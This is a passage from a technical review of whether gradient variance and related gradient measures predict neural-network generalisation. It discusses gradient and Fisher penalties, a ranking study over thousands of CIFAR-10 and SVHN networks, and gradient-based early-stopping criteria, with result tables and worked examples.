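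Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, compared different penalties on the same network. They trained a ResNet18 with batches of 128 or 5,120, then added penalties to the large-batch runs to see which would recover small-batch accuracy. They split each large batch into micro-batches of 128 and penalised the squared length of each micro-batch's gradient. A Fisher version used labels drawn from the network's predictions. A Jacobian version left out the residuals and penalised the sensitivity of a random combination of the outputs. They tuned the learning rate and the penalty's strength for each method, and measured these test accuracies in per cent:

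| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batches | 92.33 | 71.01 | 39.64 | 93.69 |
| Large batches | 90.00 | 66.45 | 27.71 | 90.37 |
| Large batches, gradient penalty | 91.98 | 70.22 | 37.78 | 92.77 |
| Large batches, Fisher penalty | 91.79 | 71.19 | 40.25 | 93.72 |
| Large batches, Jacobian penalty | 90.46 | 66.41 | 26.07 | 92.08 |

The gradient and Fisher penalties recovered most or all of the lost accuracy on every data set, while the Jacobian penalty clearly helped only on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Sensitivity alone therefore seems to be the wrong thing to penalise, at least when the penalty weights the outputs randomly.

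The effect of the gradient penalty also depended on micro-batch size. The noise contributes only a twentieth as much to the squared gradient with micro-batches of 2,560 as with micro-batches of 128, so the penalty acts more on the average gradient. With the larger micro-batches, accuracy with the penalty fell to 64.23 per cent on CIFAR-100, below the 66.45 per cent without any penalty. On Tiny-ImageNet the penalty still helped, but much less than with the smaller micro-batches. These results are some of the best evidence that reducing the variance between examples, and not just the length of the average gradient, improves generalisation.

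### The Fisher penalty and the first epochs

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) introduced the Fisher penalty in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*. They observed that when the learning rate is too small, the trace of the Fisher matrix often rises sharply in the first few epochs, and the network later overfits badly. Across learning rates, a larger trace early in training correlated with lower final test accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

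To test whether the early rise in the trace was harmful, they penalised the trace during training. Their Fisher penalty is the squared length of a batch gradient computed with labels drawn from the network's predictions, a quantity they found to be strongly correlated with the trace. Without a penalty, a simple convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached 76.94 per cent test accuracy at the best learning rate and 71.32 per cent at a much smaller one. At the smaller rate, an ordinary gradient penalty raised accuracy to 75.73 per cent and the Fisher penalty raised it to 79.66 per cent. The benefit was less consistent at the best learning rate with data augmentation, where the Fisher penalty raised one network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 59.82 to 65.08 per cent but left another's at about 74 per cent.

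Starting the penalty late in training gave clearly worse results than starting it early, although a short delay at the beginning seemed to help. In a related experiment, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained two networks for 20 epochs with different amounts of regularisation, then continued training each one in eight separate runs with the same weak regularisation. The runs that started from the network with the smaller Fisher trace were more likely to end in flat minima.

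The penalty also reduced memorisation of wrong labels. When a quarter of the CIFAR-100 training labels were random, it raised one network's test accuracy from 41.74 to 60.18 per cent. Mislabelled examples had larger gradients than the others. The penalty narrowed this difference and slowed the fitting of wrong labels more than the fitting of correct ones. Jastrzębski and colleagues list the slower learning on correctly labelled examples as a limitation, along with having tested only image tasks.

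### When a penalty harms

Zhao and colleagues found that a gradient penalty can raise test error in vision transformers trained with Adam when combined with warmup, a common practice of starting with a very low learning rate and raising it gradually. For their largest transformer on CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced test error from 18.72 to 16.11 per cent without warmup, but increased it from 10.83 to 12.36 per cent with warmup.

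They explain the problem through Adam's running averages of squared gradients, which set its step sizes. If gradients are already shrinking early in training, a penalty makes them shrink faster, and the step sizes become less stable. Their analysis treats the gradients as independent random draws, so it is only a rough model of training. But weakening the penalty during warmup, or leaving it out until warmup ended, removed the problem and in almost all cases improved on ordinary training. This fits Jastrzębski and colleagues' finding that a short delay helped, though their penalty still had to start early to work well.

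### From penalty to diagnosis

These experiments show that lowering gradient variance, or something closely tied to it, can improve generalisation. For variance to work as a diagnostic, however, differences in variance must go with differences in the generalisation gap, whatever causes the variance to differ. In the formula of Smith and colleagues, for instance, variance affects where SGD goes only if it changes from one set of parameters to another. If it were large but the same everywhere, it would not make SGD drift, and its size would not tell us anything about the solution SGD reached.

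When Geiping and colleagues added their gradient penalty without changing the learning rate, accuracy rose from 93.85 to 94.70 per cent. Doubling the learning rate with the penalty in place raised it to 95.54 per cent, whereas doubling it without the penalty slightly lowered accuracy, so part of the benefit came from larger steps that the penalty made usable. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that penalising gradients computed with completely random labels worked about as well as the Fisher penalty, reaching 79.76 per cent on CIFAR-10 in the test described above. Such gradients contain no information about how well the network fits its training labels, so the success of penalising them only weakly supports using ordinary training gradients to detect overfitting.

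Smaller gradients did not always accompany better networks either. Novack and colleagues found that the ordinary gradient penalty made micro-batch gradients much smaller than those of small-batch SGD late in training. The Fisher penalty kept them closer in size to SGD's and gave higher accuracy on three of the four data sets. Zhao and colleagues measured smaller gradients with their penalty in every comparison they plotted, including those where it increased the test error. When Smith and colleagues strengthened their penalty, the squared batch gradients at the end of training kept shrinking, while test accuracy rose to a peak and then declined.

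## Gradient variance compared across thousands of trained networks

Comparing networks that differ in many ways is a more direct test of gradient variance than adding a penalty. Jiang and colleagues trained thousands of networks with different settings and compared their generalisation gaps with about 40 measures, including gradient variance. Their study is the main evidence for the claim that gradient variance can rank trained networks by how well they generalise.

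### Thousands of networks at one training loss

The researchers trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and varied seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training): batch size, learning rate, weight decay, depth, width, optimiser and dropout rate, which controls how much of the network is randomly switched off at each training step. Each hyperparameter had three possible values, such as batches of 32, 64 or 128 images, so there were 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. With repetitions and a second data set, the study covered more than 10,000 networks.

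Each run ended when its cross-entropy reached 0.01, not after a fixed number of steps. With a fixed number of steps, some networks would fit the training data more closely than others, and Jiang and colleagues noticed that the training loss alone could then predict the generalisation gap very well. They discarded the networks that never reached 0.01, fewer than 5 per cent of the total. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2 (about 0.69), so a network with a mean loss of 0.01 can misclassify at most 1.4 per cent of its training images. The generalisation gap in this study is therefore almost the same as the test error.

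Comparing networks at equal loss also removes most of the effect of residual size on gradient variance. The remaining differences partly reflect how flat each network's minimum is, as the previous section explained.

The networks were trained without data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips and crops). Augmented networks often could not reach a loss of 0.01. They also generalise better, so a measure could have predicted the generalisation gap just by reflecting which networks used augmentation. The study therefore doesn't cover one of the most common ways of reducing overfitting.

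All the networks used batch normalisation. Before measuring anything, Jiang and colleagues folded each normalisation step into the weights of the layer before it, so that the network computed the same outputs without that step. This removes one of the rescaling problems described earlier, because doubling a normalised layer's original weights halves the factor by which the normalisation multiplies them, so the folded weights and their gradients stay the same. Folding does not prevent one layer's scale from rising while the next layer's falls.

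They measured the variance of the gradient over training examples after the first epoch and again at the end of training. Their formula doesn't specify whether they summed the variance over the parameters or averaged it. This choice could change the ranking of networks that differ in depth or width, but not the ranking of networks of the same size.

### How to score a ranking

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0 means the rankings agree on half the pairs, which is no better than chance.

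Here is a small example with made-up numbers:

| Network | Depth | Learning rate | Gradient variance | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shallow | Low | 8 | 0.20 |
| B | Shallow | High | 9 | 0.18 |
| C | Deep | Low | 3 | 0.12 |
| D | Deep | High | 4 | 0.10 |

Four of the six pairs are in the right order and two, A–B and C–D, are in the wrong order, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. But τ is positive only because of the pairs that differ in depth. Between networks with the same depth, the one with the larger variance always has the smaller gap.

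To detect this problem, Jiang and colleagues also computed a score called Ψ. For each hyperparameter, they grouped networks that differed only in that hyperparameter, computed τ within each group and averaged the results. Ψ is the mean of these averages across hyperparameters. In the example, the average is 1 for depth (A–C and B–D) and −1 for learning rate (A–B and C–D), so Ψ is 0. The actual study had 729 groups of three networks for each hyperparameter.

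Something similar could have happened on CIFAR-10. A measure that identified a network's depth perfectly but was otherwise random would have had a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

Their third test uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the network with the larger gradient variance has the wider gap in 65.6 per cent of random pairs, knowing which variance is larger removes about 7 per cent of the uncertainty about which gap is wider. Some of that information may come from a hyperparameter that affects both the variance and the gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore recomputed the mutual information within groups of pairs that had the same combination of values for one or two hyperparameters. One group might contain the pairs in which the first network had a high learning rate and the second a low one. They did this for every choice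 of up to two hyperparameters and kept the lowest result.

This test is stricter than a plain correlation, but it can't rule out the combined effect of three or more hyperparameters. It also ignores whether a relationship is positive or negative, so a measure based on the largest stretching factor of each layer's weights got one of the highest scores even though it ranked the networks largely backwards.

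### What gradient variance predicted

The final gradient variance had a τ of 0.311 and a Ψ of 0.292, so either way it put about 65 per cent of pairs in the right order. The best sharpness measure had a τ of 0.484 and a Ψ of 0.516, or about 75 per cent. That measure depends on how far one can change every weight, in proportion to its size, before the training error reaches about 10 per cent even for the most harmful change. The scores for each hyperparameter were:

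| What differs between the networks | Final variance, CIFAR-10 | Final variance, mean of five CIFAR-10 runs | Final variance, SVHN | Variance after one epoch, CIFAR-10 | Best sharpness measure, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.452 | 0.366 | 0.213 | 0.071 | 0.570 |
| Dropout | 0.119 | 0.004 | −0.186 | 0.378 | 0.148 |
| Learning rate | 0.427 | 0.307 | 0.246 | 0.376 | 0.762 |
| Depth | 0.141 | 0.081 | 0.034 | −0.517 | 0.824 |
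| Optimiser | 0.245 | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.121 | 0.297 |
| Weight decay | 0.432 | 0.449 | 0.321 | 0.221 | 0.741 |
| Width | 0.230 | 0.162 | 0.115 | 0.037 | 0.269 |
| Ψ | 0.292 | 0.221 | 0.131 | 0.098 | 0.516 |
| τ over all pairs | 0.311 | 0.252 | 0.059 | 0.070 | 0.484 |

In the main experiment, larger final gradient variance was associated with a wider generalisation gap whichever hyperparameter changed. Few other measures were as consistent. Many measures based on the size of the weights failed to predict the gap when dropout changed, because more dropout made the weights larger but the gap smaller. Jiang and colleagues found it surprising that gradient variance was predictive and believed they were the first to observe this.

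The scores look worse than they are, partly because many of the networks had nearly equal gaps, which no measure can reliably order. As a benchmark, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their true gap plus random noise. Ψ was only 0.487 with noise of 2 percentage points, and 0.256 with 5 percentage points. By this standard, final gradient variance was about as useful for comparing similar networks as knowing each gap to within roughly 5 points.

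The mutual information test also found a real but weak relationship. In the least favourable case, gradient variance removed 3.3 per cent of the uncertainty about which network had the wider gap, compared with 5.4 per cent for the best sharpness measure and almost nothing for random numbers.

However, the results were weaker when Jiang and colleagues repeated the main experiment five times. The average τ fell to 0.252 and the average Ψ to 0.221, and the relationship disappeared for dropout. The τ for gradient variance also varied much more across the five runs than that of most other measures, with a standard deviation of 0.031, ten times that of the best sharpness measure.

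The number of steps a network took to reach a training loss of 0.1 predicted its generalisation gap about as well as gradient variance did. Networks that took more steps tended to have smaller gaps, with an average τ of −0.263 and an average Ψ of −0.285 over the five runs. Hyperparameters can predict the gap even better. In the main experiment, ranking networks that differed only in dropout by their dropout rate gave a score of 0.969.

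Gradient variance after one epoch was a poor overall guide to the final generalisation gap. Its τ was 0.070 in the main experiment and slightly negative on average over the five runs, mainly because deeper networks usually had larger variance after one epoch but smaller gaps at the end. Between networks that differed only in learning rate, early variance was more informative, with a score of 0.376. Similarly, Jastrzębski and colleagues compared learning rates and found that a larger Fisher trace early in training went with lower test accuracy.

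Gradient variance did much worse on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The τ for final variance was 0.059, which corresponds to ordering 53 per cent of pairs correctly. Depth strongly affected the generalisation gap on SVHN, and ranking the networks by depth alone would have given a τ of 0.62, but gradient variance barely reflected the effect of depth. The best sharpness measure did even better on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, with a τ of 0.568. Jiang and colleagues describe their SVHN results as consistent with those on CIFAR-10, which is reasonable for sharpness but much less so for gradient variance.

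### Could leftover differences in loss explain the result?

The training losses were not exactly equal. Repeatedly evaluating the loss on the whole training set would have taken too long, so Jiang and colleagues estimated it from 100 random mini-batches. The true final losses formed a distribution centred on 0.01 with a long tail. These small differences predicted the gap to some extent, with a τ of 0.149 and a Ψ of 0.147. Networks with higher losses tended to have wider gaps.

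Differences in loss between networks could inflate the score of gradient variance. When the loss on an example is small, its residual is roughly proportional to the loss. If one network's loss is 0.012 on every example and another's is 0.010, the first has residuals about 20 per cent larger. If the two networks' outputs are equally sensitive to their weights, the first network's gradient variance is about 44 per cent larger.

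The effect might be large for batch size, where the leftover loss scored 0.440 and gradient variance 0.452, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result. A noisy stand-in for the loss should not predict the gap better than the loss itself, yet gradient variance had twice the overall τ. In the strictest mutual information test, the variance removed 3.3 per cent of the uncertainty and the loss 0.4 per cent. For dropout, the two had opposite signs because networks with higher leftover loss had smaller gaps, so the loss may have masked part of a relationship between variance and the gap.

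On SVHN, the leftover loss had almost no overall relationship with the gap (τ of −0.07), and gradient variance had only a weak one. This is compatible with the loss having strengthened the relationship between gradient variance and the gap on CIFAR-10, but the two data sets differ in other ways, such as the importance of depth. A direct check would compare pairs of networks whose exact losses match.

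Even exactly equal losses would not rule out a larger gradient variance caused by a few badly fitted images, as an earlier example showed.

### Averages can hide consistent failures

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to averaging a measure's performance across settings. It argues that if a measure explains why networks generalise, it should work in every setting that the explanation covers. If a measure always ranks two networks correctly in nine settings and always incorrectly in a tenth, its average error is only 10 per cent, but its failure in the tenth setting contradicts the explanation.

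They combined five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training-set sizes and two data sets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They trained each of the 1,000 combinations with ten random seeds, again to a cross-entropy of 0.01. A setting is a pair of combinations that differ in one hyperparameter, such as three versus four blocks of layers. With ten seeds per combination, each setting has 100 pairs of networks. The sign-error is the share of these pairs that a measure ranks in the wrong order, and the robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in any setting.

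They also removed comparisons that the test set was too small to settle. With 10,000 test images, they kept a pair only if the two gaps differed by about 2 percentage points or more. Of 4,000 settings in which only the width changed, 328 had enough usable pairs. Jiang and colleagues did not filter their comparisons this way, so noise probably lowered some of their scores, especially for width.

All 24 measures that Dziugaite and colleagues tested had a robust sign-error of 100 per cent, meaning that each ranked every usable pair incorrectly in at least one setting. Some measures, including several based on flatness, did well in most settings, and most correctly predicted that more training data would narrow the gap.

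Gradient variance was not among the 24 measures. Those in their appendix are based on parameter counts, margins (how far the correct class's score exceeds the others), several kinds of weight norm, and flatness. Their results do not show that gradient variance fails in the same way, although the scores from Jiang and colleagues give some reason to expect it. In a group of three networks without ties, τ can only be 1, ⅓, −⅓ or −1. An average below ⅓ means at least one group was mostly in the wrong order, and gradient variance averaged below ⅓ for dropout, depth, optimiser and width. Training with more seeds would show whether these failures were consistent or noise.

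A single consistent failure is a serious problem for a theory of generalisation, but someone choosing between networks might accept a measure that is right in 90 per cent of settings. Gradient variance falls short of even that looser standard, since it ordered only about 61 to 65 per cent of similar CIFAR-10 networks correctly.

### Measures that change when the network hardly does

Another test is to change the training slightly, in a way that barely affects test error, and check whether the measure also stays about the same. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, call a measure fragile if it does not. One of their main examples is the path norm, which is calculated by squaring the weights, multiplying them along each path through the network and adding up the results. In the main experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the path norm had a τ of 0.373, slightly better than gradient variance.

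Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on different amounts of Fashion-MNIST data. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started around 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and both rose and fell. Reducing Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised it above 100,000. These changes barely affected the test error.

They also found that once the network had classified every training image correctly, the path norm slowly declined with SGD but kept rising with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01. Gradient variance has a similar weakness, since it can keep shrinking as predictions become more confident. Stopping every network at the same loss, as Jiang and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem but limits their result to networks at the same loss.

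Some networks produce outputs that do not depend on the scale of their weights. For these networks, Zhang and Louis prove that replacing a constant learning rate and weight decay with an exponentially growing learning rate and a matching schedule of weight decay leaves the outputs unchanged at every step. The weights can end up with very different lengths, so any measure that depends on their length can change by orders of magnitude. Raw gradient variance is one such measure, because it shrinks as the weights grow. Folding the normalisation into the weights prevents this, so it is an essential step when comparing gradient variance across such networks.

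Low fragility does not ensure that a measure tracks test error either. Zhang and Louis found that a flatness measure from the earlier comparisons was much less sensitive to training settings than the path norm. However, its value was nearly the same for handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, although test errors on the three differed greatly.

### Gradients with respect to the input

One can also differentiate the loss with respect to an image's pixels instead of the network's parameters. The length of this input gradient measures how much small changes to the image affect the loss.

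In a linear model with output w·x and squared loss, a residual of r gives a parameter gradient of rx and an input gradient of rw. If r = 0.1, x has length 5 and w has length 20, the parameter gradient has length 0.5 and the input gradient has length 2. Both shrink as the residual shrinks, but the parameter gradient also depends on x and the input gradient on w. Input gradients have the advantage that they stay the same under any rescaling of the weights that leaves the network's outputs unchanged for every image.

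Jiang and colleagues report results for the input-gradient norm in their appendix. Averaged over five CIFAR-10 runs, its τ was 0.384 and its Ψ was 0.337, both clearly above those of gradient variance. On SVHN its τ was 0.636, but much of that came from ordering networks of different depths almost perfectly, and its Ψ was only 0.217.

### Networks tested on corrupted images

A newer comparison covers both kinds of gradient and does not stop networks at equal loss. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained three-layer convolutional networks, 32-layer residual networks and Network in Network models, the type that Jiang and colleagues had used. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with many combinations of hyperparameters and five seeds, then tested it on ordinary images, corrupted versions and sequences of slightly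 perturbed versions.

The table shows how several measures ranked these networks. The first three columns of scores give τ for the ordinary generalisation gap. The last two give Ψ, averaged over the three types, for the ordinary gap and for the gap between training images and corrupted images. Nakai and colleagues measured gradient variance between mini-batches. The parameter-gradient norm is the typical length of a mini-batch gradient. I calculated the scores for the three-layer network from the published averages.

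| Measure | Network in Network | Residual network | Three-layer network | Ψ, ordinary images | Ψ, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final gradient variance | −0.31 | 0.35 | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| Parameter-gradient norm | −0.35 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.32 | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.03 | 0.18 |
| Training cross-entropy | −0.41 | 0.27 | −0.02 | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| Sharpness, scaled by weight size | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

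On ordinary images, the three gradient measures did not predict the generalisation gap on average. Larger gradients went with wider gaps in the residual networks but narrower gaps in Network in Network. Training loss correlated with the gap in the same direction as the gradients did in each of these two types, which suggests that the gradients mostly reflected how closely each network had fit its data. This would be expected when the networks' losses are not equal, since the prediction residuals affect all three measures. The study also differs from the one by Jiang and colleagues in its hyperparameter values and in how it measures variance, so the missing loss control may not be the only reason for the different result.

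The gradient measures did better on average on corrupted images, but their scores again differed between network types. For Network in Network, final gradient variance had a Ψ of 0.34, compared with 0.13 for the residual networks and about 0.05 for the three-layer network. The results also depend on how one defines the gap. Nakai and colleagues repeated the analysis using the drop in accuracy from ordinary test images to corrupted ones, which leaves out training accuracy. The τ for final gradient variance was 0.37 for Network in Network and −0.31 for the residual networks. The training loss again had similar scores, 0.31 and −0.32.

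They also tested whether each measure could select, from a set of candidates, the network with the smallest gap between training images and corrupted or perturbed ones. For this test they kept only networks with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01, which brings the comparison closer to the one by Jiang and colleagues. They scored each selection by its regret, which is the difference between the selected network's gap and the best gap, divided by the difference between the worst and best gaps. If the best gap is 0.30, the worst is 0.50 and the selected network's is 0.33, the regret is 0.03/0.20 = 0.15.

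Selecting the network with the smallest input-gradient norm gave an average regret of 0.135, much lower than the 0.394 from a random choice and close to the best result, 0.132, which came from a sharpness measure. Selecting the network with the highest accuracy on ordinary validation images gave 0.178. The advantage of input gradients over validation accuracy is too small to be reliable, because the 95 per cent intervals overlap widely (0.088 to 0.189 for input gradients and 0.111 to 0.255 for validation accuracy). The test also favours input gradients, because corruption changes the pixels and accuracy on ordinary validation images does not measure how a network reacts to such changes.

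These figures do not apply to parameter gradients. Nakai and colleagues report an average regret of 0.221 for a group of five measures: the input-gradient norm, the parameter-gradient norm, two versions of gradient variance and the gradient noise scale. If all five were available for every set of candidates, the four parameter-gradient measures averaged about 0.24, which is better than choosing at random but worse than choosing by validation accuracy.

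## Gradient size and variance as a signal to stop training

Using gradients to decide when to stop a single run is harder than using them to rank finished networks at equal training loss. During a run, the falling loss and changes in the learning rate alter the gradients whether or not the network is overfitting, so a stopping rule has to distinguish these effects from those of overfitting.

### Gradient disparity

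Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, propose stopping when the distance between the gradients of different mini-batches grows. They compare two steps that SGD could take from the same parameters, one on batch S₁ and one on batch S₂. The generalisation penalty for S₂ is how much higher its loss is after the step on S₁ than after the step on S₂. If these penalties are consistently large, each step mostly fits the network to details specific to one batch.

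For small steps, the penalties follow directly from the two batch gradients, g₁ and g₂. With learning rate η, a step on S₁ changes the loss on S₂ by −η g₁·g₂, and a step on S₂ changes it by −η‖g₂‖². The penalty for S₂ is therefore η g₂·(g₂ − g₁). The penalty for S₁ is η g₁·(g₁ − g₂), and the two add up to

η‖g₁ − g₂‖².

Forouzesh and Thiran call the distance ‖g₁ − g₂‖ the gradient disparity. Because this derivation needs the loss to be almost linear over a step, they rely mainly on a PAC-Bayesian bound. Bounds of this type concern networks with random noise added to their parameters, and they grow with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here the distributions are those of the noisy parameters after each of the two possible steps. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every coordinate, the divergence is η²‖g₁ − g₂‖²/(2σ²). For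 batches of m examples, the expected penalties in classification error then add up, with probability at least 1 − δ, to at most

2√[(η²‖g₁ − g₂‖²/σ² + 2 ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 2)].

With m = 128 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.74 even if the two gradients are identical. The bound is a reason to look at the disparity, but it guarantees very little.

Gradient disparity is another way of measuring gradient variance. Write each batch gradient as the mean gradient plus an error, gᵢ = ḡ + eᵢ. The mean cancels in the difference, so

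‖g₁ − g₂‖² = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖² − 2e₁·e₂.

For independent batches of size B, the last term averages to zero and each of the others averages tr Σ/B, so the expected squared disparity is 2 tr Σ/B. If tr Σ is 500 and B is 128, the expected squared disparity is 7.8, and a typical disparity is about 2.8.

Forouzesh and Thiran derive a similar identity that also contains the dot product g₁·g₂. They suggest this term may explain why the disparity correlated more strongly with test loss than the variance did in seven of eight settings. But for independent batches, the dot product equals ‖ḡ‖² on average, so it cancels. The advantage more likely comes from averaging distances instead of squared distances, which gives less weight to occasional extreme batches. The disparity and the variance gave identical results as stopping signals in every comparison.

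In practice, they take five training batches per epoch, average the disparity over all pairs of batches, and stop training once this average has risen for the fifth time. A stricter version requires five rises in a row.

### How rescaling changes the signal

The raw disparity tends to fall during training because the gradients shrink. To correct for this, Forouzesh and Thiran divide the losses in each batch by their standard deviation before computing the gradients. In one network, the rescaled disparity had a correlation of 0.91 with the test loss, compared with 0.79 when they instead divided each gradient by its own standard deviation.

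Rescaling can turn a falling signal into a rising one. Suppose 80 per cent of a two-class training set is correctly labelled and 20 per cent is mislabelled, and a classifier gives the correctly labelled examples a probability of 0.9 for their given label and the mislabelled ones 0.05. The mean squared residual is 0.38 and the standard deviation of the losses is 1.16. After more training, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.8, so the network has memorised the wrong labels. The mean squared residual drops to 0.016 and the standard deviation to 0.085. If the sensitivities have not changed and the mean gradient is negligible, the gradient variance falls by a factor of about 23, but the rescaled disparity almost triples.

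The rescaled disparity rises because a residual cannot exceed √2, while the loss on a badly misclassified example has no upper limit. When such an example improves, its loss falls by a much larger proportion than its gradient does. Here the rise is a correct warning, because the network is fitting wrong labels. But the disparity would rise in exactly the same way if the difficult 20 per cent were correctly labelled and learning them improved the network.

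### Results against cross-validation

Forouzesh and Thiran compare their rule with k-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into k parts and trains k networks, each with a different part held out for validation. They used five folds for small training sets and ten for sets in which half of the labels were random. For the noisy sets, they also retrained a network on all the data for the number of epochs that cross-validation had suggested. With both methods stopping at the fifth increase, the test accuracies in per cent were:

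| Training data | Cross-validation | Cross-validation, then retraining on all data | Gradient disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 1,280 images | 6.79 | – | 9.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,280 images | 35.98 | – | 36.96 |
| MNIST, 256 images | 62.62 | – | 79.12 |
| CIFAR-100, half random labels | 9.62 | 10.11 | 10.41 |
| CIFAR-10, half random labels | 34.88 | 35.40 | 36.98 |
| MNIST, half random labels | 97.28 | 97.31 | 97.32 |

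On the small clean sets, five-fold cross-validation trains each network on only 80 per cent of the images. Forouzesh and Thiran conclude that both methods find the right moment to stop when there is no label noise, and that gradient disparity does better because it uses all the data. The large difference on 256 MNIST images also depends on how many increases each method waits for before stopping. Gradient disparity did 16.5 percentage points better than cross-validation at the fifth increase and 3.4 points better at the tenth, but 11 points worse at the first. Both methods did best when they waited for about 20 increases, so at the fifth they had stopped well before any harmful overfitting.

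Retraining on all the data gives a fairer comparison on the noisy sets. In that comparison, the advantage of gradient disparity was between 0.01 and 1.6 points, which is within the variation between runs. On all three sets, the networks stopped by gradient disparity also had a higher test loss than the retrained networks (2.52 against 2.20 on CIFAR-10).

A test on knee scans from 1,130 patients had a similar result. Gradient disparity scored 0.6 to 2.0 points higher than cross-validation on the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes. With either method, stopping after five increases in a row instead of five in total raised the score for detecting abnormalities from about 72 to 88, so the stopping rule mattered far more than the choice of signal.

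These results suggest that gradient disparity can replace k-fold cross-validation on small or noisy data sets with much less computation, since it needs one training run instead of k. They are weaker evidence that gradient disparity finds a better stopping point.

### Stopping when the gradient is no larger than its noise

Mahsereci and colleagues take the mean gradient into account as well as the variance. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, start from the fact that the gradient on N training examples would not be exactly zero even if the gradient over all possible data were. Sampling error alone would give its k-th coordinate a variance of vₖ/N, where vₖ is the variance of the per-sample gradients in that coordinate. Their evidence-based criterion stops training when

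average over k of (N ḡₖ²/vₖ) < 1.

Suppose a model has two parameters and 100 training examples, and the per-sample gradients have variances of 4 and 1. The sampling error in the mean gradient then has variances of 0.04 and 0.01. If the mean gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the ratios of its squared components to these variances are 2.25 and 1, which average about 1.6, and training continues. Once the mean gradient has shrunk to (0.2, 0.05), the average is about 0.6 and training stops.

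Multiplying all gradients by the same number does not change these ratios, so the criterion needs no rescaling when residuals shrink together. If every coordinate had the same variance, the criterion would stop training when the gradient noise scale, tr Σ/‖ḡ‖², exceeded the number of training examples.

The criterion is justified only if the training gradient is a fair sample of the gradients from new data. Training makes the sample less representative because it reduces ḡ. If full-batch descent settles at a minimum where the per-sample gradients still differ, it will eventually meet the criterion, even if the test loss never rises. Mahsereci and colleagues showed this problem on artificial quadratic losses with 1,000 parameters. The criterion worked well when the path to the training minimum passed a point with lower loss on new data than the minimum itself. When they changed only the starting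 point, so that the path no longer passed such a point, the criterion stopped training too early.

*ScoreStop* (Hines and Hines, 2026) avoids this difficulty with a related test for boosted decision trees. The test also checks whether the gradients are compatible with a model that is already the best possible for new data, but it is computed on validation examples, so it loses the advantage of not needing a validation set.

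Mahsereci and colleagues tested their criterion on three real data sets. On a breast cancer set with 200 training examples, they compared it with holding out 60 of them for validation. The validation loss fell throughout training, so validation never triggered a stop. The evidence-based criterion stopped slightly early, but its test loss with all 200 examples was lower than at any point of the run with 140. On SECTOR, a set of company web pages, the test loss levelled off without rising. The criterion again stopped too early but did better than validation because it had more training data.

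The MNIST results are a better test of the stopping point itself, because 10,000 validation images gave a reliable estimate of the test loss and the additional training data made little difference. For a network with 12 million parameters, the criterion did at least as well as validation in three SGD runs, but in full-batch training it stopped too early, at a test loss of 0.12 instead of 0.09.

The SGD version replaces ḡ with a batch gradient and N with the batch size. The expected square of a batch gradient includes its sampling noise, so the average ratio stays close to 1 however small the mean gradient becomes. At a minimum of the training loss, batches of 128 drawn without replacement from 50,000 images would give a ratio of about 0.997. Small errors in the estimated variances can therefore determine when training stops, which may be why the quality of the stopping points varied between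 configurations.

In a side experiment, Mahsereci and colleagues applied the ratio to each weight separately and froze the weights whose gradients could no longer be distinguished from noise. By the end they had frozen about half of the network, with a similar test loss, and the frozen share grew faster once overfitting began. *GradES* (2025) stops training whole weight matrices in transformers based on their gradients, but it is designed to detect convergence, which can happen without overfitting.

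### Variance of the outputs instead of the gradients

Different batches may change the parameters in different ways but have the same effect on the predictions. In *Optimization Variance*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021) therefore measure how much the choice of batch affects the network's outputs. For a given image, they compute the logits that the network would have after one update on each of several batches. The optimisation variance is the variance of these logits divided by their mean squared length. For example, if updates on two batches would give the logits (5, 1) and (7, 1), the variance is 1, the mean squared length is 38 and the optimisation variance is 0.026.

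Averaged over 1,000 training images, this quantity closely followed the test error of several convolutional networks. It often did so even when noisy labels caused epoch-wise double descent, in which the test error falls, rises and then falls again. To use it as a stopping rule, Zhang and colleagues smoothed it over ten epochs and stopped training after ten epochs without improvement. They compared this with stopping in the same way based on test accuracy. The two methods always gave similar test errors, although in one case they stopped about 60 epochs apart.

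Gradient variance also tracked test accuracy in these experiments, but less closely. For small updates, optimisation variance is the gradient variance weighted by the Jacobian, so differences between gradients have little effect on it in directions that barely change the outputs. It is also divided by the size of the logits, which accounts for the network's growing confidence. Zhang and colleagues report that without this division, the measure no longer indicated generalisation, especially early in training. Gradient variance was also harder to compare between networks of different widths. Neither measure works in every setting, and Zhang and colleagues found no strong correlation between optimisation variance and test accuracy across very different architectures.

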